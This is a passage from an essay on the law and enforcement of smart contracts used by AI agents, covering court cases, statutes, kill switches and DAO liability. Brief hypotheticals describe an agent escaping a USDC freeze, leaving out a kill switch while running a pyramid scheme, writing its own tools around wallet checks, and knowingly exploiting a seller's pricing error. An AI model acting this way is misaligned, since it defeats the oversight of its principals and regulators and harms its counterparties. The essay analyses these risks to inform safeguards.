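Blockchains also give the authorities some useful powers. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of x402 payments by value used USDC, which Circle can freeze. An agent trying to escape could exchange its USDC for ether, but it would have to do so before Circle froze it.

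The public ledger also makes money easier to trace. Ling and colleagues could follow funds from one source through hundreds of wallets and back again without asking any company for its records. But they often couldn't identify the people behind the wallets. Hodge points out that owners register agents voluntarily and that nobody verifies their claims, so tracing may lead to an address without revealing who is responsible.

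Some people want to use blockchain technology to control agents directly. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) describes the Advanced AI Society, a group whose members include several blockchain figures. The group is developing "proof of control", which would require agents to prove that they had permission to act and would prevent them from falsifying their logs. Tricia Wang, who leads the group, argues that people can't approve trillions of transactions one by one. The idea could work for services that turn away agents without proof, but an agent that breaks into a website can bypass that check.

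Marino and Juels recommend testing agents for dangerous uses of blockchains before release, monitoring their accounts, and having a person approve unusual payments. They also suggest research into spending limits, wallets that require several signatures, reversible transactions and kill switches. These measures seem most useful against mistakes and thefts like those involving Lobstar Wilde and AIxbt, where the principal wants the limits to work.

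Safeguards such as kill switches would be less effective against an agent that was trying to avoid them. A kill switch is a function that lets a designated key stop a contract. If the agent holds the key, the switch doesn't protect users from the agent, and if someone else holds it, users have to trust that person not to stop the contract without good reason. An agent running a pyramid scheme would probably leave the switch out. Wallet software could be set to deploy only contracts that have one, but as Marino and Juels note, agents may be able to write their own tools for using a blockchain.

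## Court decisions and statutes: how law treats and compares with enforcement by code

If an AI agent runs a pyramid scheme through a smart contract with no kill switch, a court can still order the agent's principal to repay the victims, provided someone can find the principal. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents that trade or sign contracts, so the closest guides are cases about simpler trading programs, code that nobody can change, and DAOs.

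### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a deal

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned trades made automatically by a cryptocurrency exchange's software. Quoine ran the exchange and kept its market active with a program that placed orders using prices copied from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange's software used those orders to calculate that two customers couldn't repay the ether they had borrowed, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

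That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program fell back on a fixed price when the market was nearly empty. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, had set it at 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although a completed order was "irreversible" under its own terms, and B2C2 sued.

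Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. But neither side knew about these trades until they had happened. Quoine asked the court to imagine what the traders would have known and agreed if they had met on the floor of an exchange. The majority called this "wholly artificial" and looked at the programmer, Boonen, instead. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They considered the whole period from when the program was written until the trades took place, so a trader who discovers a mistake and lets the program run can't plead ignorance.

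The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. It also thought the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because they had misjudged how reliable the exchange was, not the terms of the trade. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but this didn't help because the notice was not part of the agreement.

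B2C2 won on breach of contract and lost a separate claim that Quoine held the bitcoin in trust for it. Singapore has no higher court, so the decision is final. The trial judge did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much that he thought this would be too hard on Quoine. He left damages for a later hearing.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *algorithmic contracts*, a commentary on the *Singapore Law Review*'s website, he would have let a court set a contract aside if a fundamental error would be obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances.

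The majority's method in *Quoine* depends on the software being deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same offer on different days. Suppose such an agent writes in its log that the seller has probably misplaced a decimal point, and then buys anyway. Its principal didn't know about the offer, and the model's developers had never heard of the seller. A court could treat the information in the log as the principal's knowledge, as courts often do with what human employees know, but *Quoine* doesn't settle the point.

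In July 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Under it, a contract may be written in code and is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. The parties can agree on who a system's actions are attributed to. If they don't, the actions are attributed to whoever uses the system to carry them out, even if the result surprises that person.

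The Model Law makes an exception for some unexpected actions by agents. Suppose a seller's agent offers a list of email addresses for 4 dollars instead of 400. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the buyer can't rely on the offer if the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew or should have known that. This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because nobody has to work out what a programmer was thinking. The rule leaves open whether a buyer "knows" something that only its agent has detected.

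### When a smart contract is also a legal contract

The Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, published *Smart Legal Contracts* in 2021. The paper defines a smart legal contract as a legally binding contract in which a program defines or automatically performs some or all of the obligations. The agreement may be in ordinary language, with code that only carries it out, or it may be partly or entirely in code. The Commission concluded that existing law could handle all three forms without a new statute.

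The Commission suggests interpreting a term written in code by asking what it would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. That meaning can differ from what the code does when it runs. For example, a programmer who read The DAO's split function might well have said that it was meant to pay each holder once.

The Commission advises parties to state in words which version prevails if the code and the text conflict, and who bears the loss if the code has a bug or an oracle is wrong. The twenty firms would need such a clause for their query limit. If their written agreement allows 50 queries in any sixty minutes, but the code counts by the clock hour, an agent that makes 50 queries just before 11 o'clock and 50 just after has followed the code but broken the agreement. A court can't edit the blockchain to correct a result, but it can order the party that gained to make a second payment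 that cancels the first.

English courts might also have to decide whether a group can keep a stake that its contract has confiscated. They won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court applied this test to an £85 charge on a driver who had stayed almost an hour too long in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing directly, but the court upheld the charge because the operator had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces for other drivers.

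By that reasoning, a 200-dollar stake is probably enforceable even if a particular resale cost the group only 30 dollars. Deterring a 10,000-dollar breach that has a one-in-four chance of detection takes a 40,000-dollar stake, which looks more doubtful because a judge may not accept poor detection as a reason to take four times what the breach was worth.

### "The code allowed it" as a defence

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about 110 million dollars in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, an exchange that ran on smart contracts. He traded with himself on Mango and bought its token, MNGO, on other exchanges, raising the token's price more than tenfold. Mango's code valued his holdings at the new price and let him borrow against them. The price then collapsed, and he left the loan unpaid. Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy". In 2024 a New York jury convicted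 him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation.

Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a false statement and he found too little evidence of one. Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) summarises the reasoning. The platform had no instructions about borrowing, no ban on manipulation, and no formal requirement to repay a loan or keep enough collateral. Prosecutors said Eisenberg had implied his collateral was sound, but the judge replied that the software had measured the collateral's market value.

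Prosecutors have appealed. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that they argue "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero. They also compare Mango's code to the software banks use to approve loans, arguing that a borrower can still defraud a bank that uses such software. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

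If the acquittal stands, it will protect fewer people than the slogan "code is law" suggests. The judge relied on the absence of written rules, so the verdict might have been different if the platform had had clear terms. Mango's design also did not excuse Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge assessed those trades by their effect on the wider market.

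A page of terms in plain language would therefore be a simple precaution for the twenty firms. If the contract is the only record of their rules, an agent that drains the stakes through a bug could argue that nobody had told it not to. Written terms would weaken that defence, though they wouldn't stop the agent from draining the stakes.

### Whether anyone owns code that nobody can change

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the privacy service Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers were using it to launder stolen money. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a shared pool, receives a password, and later withdraws 100 ether to a new address. With enough users, an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. Six users sued the Treasury. One of them had donated to Ukraine through the service to avoid attracting Russian hackers.

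The plaintiffs won in the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The law let the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership requires some control. In 2020 the developers had permanently given up their power to change at least twenty contracts, including the pools, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter the pools or keep anyone out of them. The court noted that the sanctions hadn't stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. It also held that these smart contracts were neither contracts nor services under the Treasury's rules.

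The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and in April a Texas court barred it from enforcing them again. Giving up control of a contract may put the code beyond a sanctions law, but its developers can still be convicted of crimes. A Dutch court had already sentenced one of the service's developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two other charges.

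The Fifth Circuit distinguished the pools from upgradeable contracts, which it called "mutable." This creates an awkward choice for designers. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* notes that one law for DAOs requires upgradeable contracts, and that such contracts may be open to sanctions under the court's reasoning.

The European Union has gone further in requiring control over smart contracts. Article 36 of its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers those that carry out agreements to share data. Whoever sells such a contract, or deploys one for others as a business, must make sure that somebody can stop or interrupt it. The contract must also resist errors and manipulation, control who has access, keep records after it stops, and match the terms of the agreement it carries out. The seller or deployer must assess the contract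 and declare that it complies.

This article appears to cover the twenty firms' query contract. If a software company built it for them in Europe, the company would have to include a stop function, and the firms would have to decide who could use it. The arrangement suggested earlier, in which two of five signers can pause the contract, would probably meet most of this requirement.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law. The deletion needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, and it isn't clear that they had given it by early December 2026.

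### Who answers for a DAO

The company bZeroX built smart contracts that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money, which American law allows only on registered exchanges. In 2021 it transferred control to a group of token holders, later known as Ooki DAO, and its founders told users that the change would make the project harder for regulators to reach. In 2022 the founders settled with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for 250,000 dollars, and the CFTC then sued the DAO.

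The DAO had no office or director to receive the papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The court also told the CFTC to serve the two founders, who were known to hold tokens. Several industry groups objected that software can't be a defendant. The court replied that the case was against the people who used the software to run a business together, and in December 2022 it allowed the case to continue against the DAO as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment ordering it to pay $643,542, stop trading and take down its website. The judgment stands, but it is weaker authority than a contested decision because the DAO never argued its side.

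The CFTC counted token holders who had voted as members. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this punished people for taking part in governance. A holder who voted for stricter compliance could be liable, while one who never voted would not be. In 2024, a California judge refused to dismiss claims against three investment firms that might be liable as partners in Lido, another DAO. In an ordinary partnership, each partner can be liable for all of its debts.

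AI agents could make people members of such a group without their noticing. If an agent votes on every proposal because voting takes almost no effort, its principal may become liable for decisions the principal has never read. The twenty firms could reduce this risk by forming a company or signing an agreement that limits what each owes. Either would bring back some of the paperwork that smart contracts were supposed to make unnecessary.

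### Proposals to join code and law

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between technical permission and legal responsibility. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and that some system let it act, but not which person is responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to let it act. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap".

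The remedy Blycha and colleagues propose, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would enter AI systems and data in an independent registry and tie each to an identified legal person. Each would also carry a "smart legal instrument", a set of terms that software evaluates when the agent acts. A clause in the instrument can incorporate the legislation and court decisions that apply at that moment. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues describe as a legal kill switch.

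The design separates deterministic clauses from clauses that require "semantic evaluation", where the system has to interpret words. Rule A would be deterministic. A clause that forbids an agent from breaking competition law would need interpretation, and any system that interprets it could make the same mistakes as an AI judge. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among the limits, and they leave empirical validation as an open question.

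The attribution gap may also be narrower than its name suggests. Blycha and colleagues themselves cite *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Attribution was easy because the customer knew which company ran the chatbot. It is harder when an agent is identified only by a blockchain address, and a registry would help there only if other agents refused to deal with unregistered ones.

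In 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, put forward a Legal Context Protocol that is also meant to connect code with law. In November 2025 it had introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. A service like this could hear disputes arising from a smart contract, and its awards would have legal force that a blockchain jury's verdict may lack. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce arbitration awards made abroad.

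### What perfect enforcement takes away

Critics of automated enforcement worry most about cases in which it works as designed. A police officer can let a driver off with a warning, a creditor can wait a month, and a judge can excuse a breach that prevented something worse. Code makes exceptions like these only if the programmer anticipated them.

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, showed how much discretion it can take to apply a simple rule. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the same speeds and limits, asking them to write software that would issue speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a brief excess should count and when one offence ended and the next began. They made these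 decisions once for everybody, often without noticing, rather than at the roadside as an officer would.

Some breaches also leave people better off. Suppose an agent has sold a night of computing time for 100 dollars to a buyer who values it at 150. A hospital whose own system has failed then offers 1,000 dollars for the same night. If the agent breaks its promise, returns the 100 dollars and pays the buyer another 50 for its lost gain, the buyer is no worse off and the hospital gets the computing time. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a legal duty to keep a contract means only that one must pay damages for breaking it. A smart contract that had already locked up the computing time would make the breach impossible.

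This objection is strongest against code that prevents a breach. A contract that instead took 50 dollars from the seller and gave it to the buyer would produce Holmes's result without a lawsuit. Agents can also renegotiate quickly, so the seller could offer the first buyer 200 dollars to release it from the contract. But this works only if the buyer is available and reasonable and the code allows a release.

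The loss of appeal is less of a problem in theory, since a smart contract can provide for appeals, as Kleros does. But enforcement by code changes who has to go to court. Under an ordinary agreement, the firms would have to sue a suspected reseller to get 200 dollars, but if a smart contract has already taken the money, the accused agent's principal has to sue to get it back. Neither side is likely to bring a case over 200 dollars, so in practice whoever holds the money first will usually keep it.

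The reply to the critics is that discretion and appeal are worth little to people who can't afford to use them. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that courts favour parties that litigate often, because they know the procedure and can settle the cases they expect to lose. A small supplier owed 40 dollars may write off the debt, because filing a small-claims case in California costs 30 dollars, and collecting from a customer in another country could cost far more. If the 40 dollars is already in a smart contract, the supplier gets paid when it delivers, and a larger customer can't wear it down by delaying.

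Certain enforcement protects the weaker party when it is owed money, but easy enforcement works against it when it is the debtor, as it did for the borrowers whose lenders disabled their cars. The stronger party also usually writes the code. A sensible test for a particular contract is therefore whom most of its automatic actions will be taken against, and whether they had any say in the rules.

### Merchants who keep their disputes out of court

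Some trades had private enforcement long before computers. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), by the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, describes how it works among diamond dealers. Members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club agree to take disputes among themselves to the club's arbitrators, who are also dealers and don't have to explain their decisions. If a member refuses to pay, the club can suspend or expel him and post his name, and diamond exchanges in other countries will post it too. Dealers buy and sell stones on a handshake, so a member who has lost the others' trust can hardly stay in business.

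Her later work on grain, *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), bears on the complaint that code is too rigid. The grain traders' tribunals applied trade rules and written terms strictly, and didn't usually treat a trader's past leniency as a change to the contract. Yet the traders often accepted late deliveries and adjusted prices for customers they wanted to keep. Bernstein distinguishes the norms merchants follow while a relationship lasts from those they want a tribunal to apply once it has broken down. Strict rules made leniency safer, because a merchant who forgave one late delivery didn't lose the right to object to the next. A smart contract leaves the same room for leniency if only the injured party can trigger its penalties.

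Expulsion frightened the diamond dealers because they couldn't come back under another name, and many belonged to communities in which their families had traded for generations. A banned agent may need only a new address to return. The merchants' arbitrators were experts who could inspect a disputed shipment, whereas a contract needs an oracle to report what arrived. Like a small merchant association, the twenty firms know who their members are, so their strongest penalty may be expulsion from the data service rather than the loss of 200 dollars.

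### Two breaches under three kinds of enforcement

Suppose one agent breaks Rule A by trying to make 80 queries in an hour, and another breaks Rule B by reselling data for 30 dollars. In the table, the platform operator is a company that runs the data service and controls its accounts. The arbitrator or court applies a written agreement that all twenty firms have signed. The fees for AI judges and juries are the illustrative ones used earlier.

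| | Smart contract | Platform operator | Arbitrator or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule A: speed** | Refuses the 51st query within seconds | Refuses it at once | Weeks or months, long after the queries |
| **Rule A: cost** | A fee for every permit, even if nobody cheats | Almost nothing per query | Probably more than the extra queries were worth |
| **Rule A: evidence** | The contract's own count, which everyone can check | Server logs, which the firms may have to take on trust | Logs, documents and witnesses |
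| **Rule A: correction of error** | None, unless someone has the power to replace the code | The same day, if the operator agrees that it made a mistake | Compensation, and sometimes an appeal |
| **Rule A: reach** | Each listed address, so a firm with two addresses gets 100 queries | Every account on the server, including pairs that look suspicious | The firm itself, however many addresses it uses |
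| **Rule A: who bears the sanction** | Nobody pays; the agent just doesn't get the data | The principal, if the operator suspends its account | The principal |
| **Rule B: speed** | Immediate once the oracle reports, which takes minutes to weeks | Hours or days after someone finds the data on sale | A month or two in a small-claims court; possibly years in a larger case |
| **Rule B: cost** | From about 20 cents for an AI judge to 90 dollars or more for a jury | Staff time | From a 30-dollar filing fee to many thousands in legal costs |
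| **Rule B: evidence** | Whatever the oracle accepts | Made-up records planted in the data, and account histories | The same, plus bank records and testimony that a court can demand |
| **Rule B: correction of error** | Only through an appeal written into the contract, or a lawsuit to get the money back | At the operator's discretion, unless its terms provide an appeal | Courts allow appeals; arbitration awards are harder to challenge |
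| **Rule B: reach** | The 200-dollar stake | The account and any deposit, but not a sale made elsewhere | The principal's other assets, wherever a court will enforce the decision |
| **Rule B: who bears the sanction** | Whoever put up the stake, even if the oracle named the wrong agent | The principal, through the loss of its account | The principal, if anyone can identify it |
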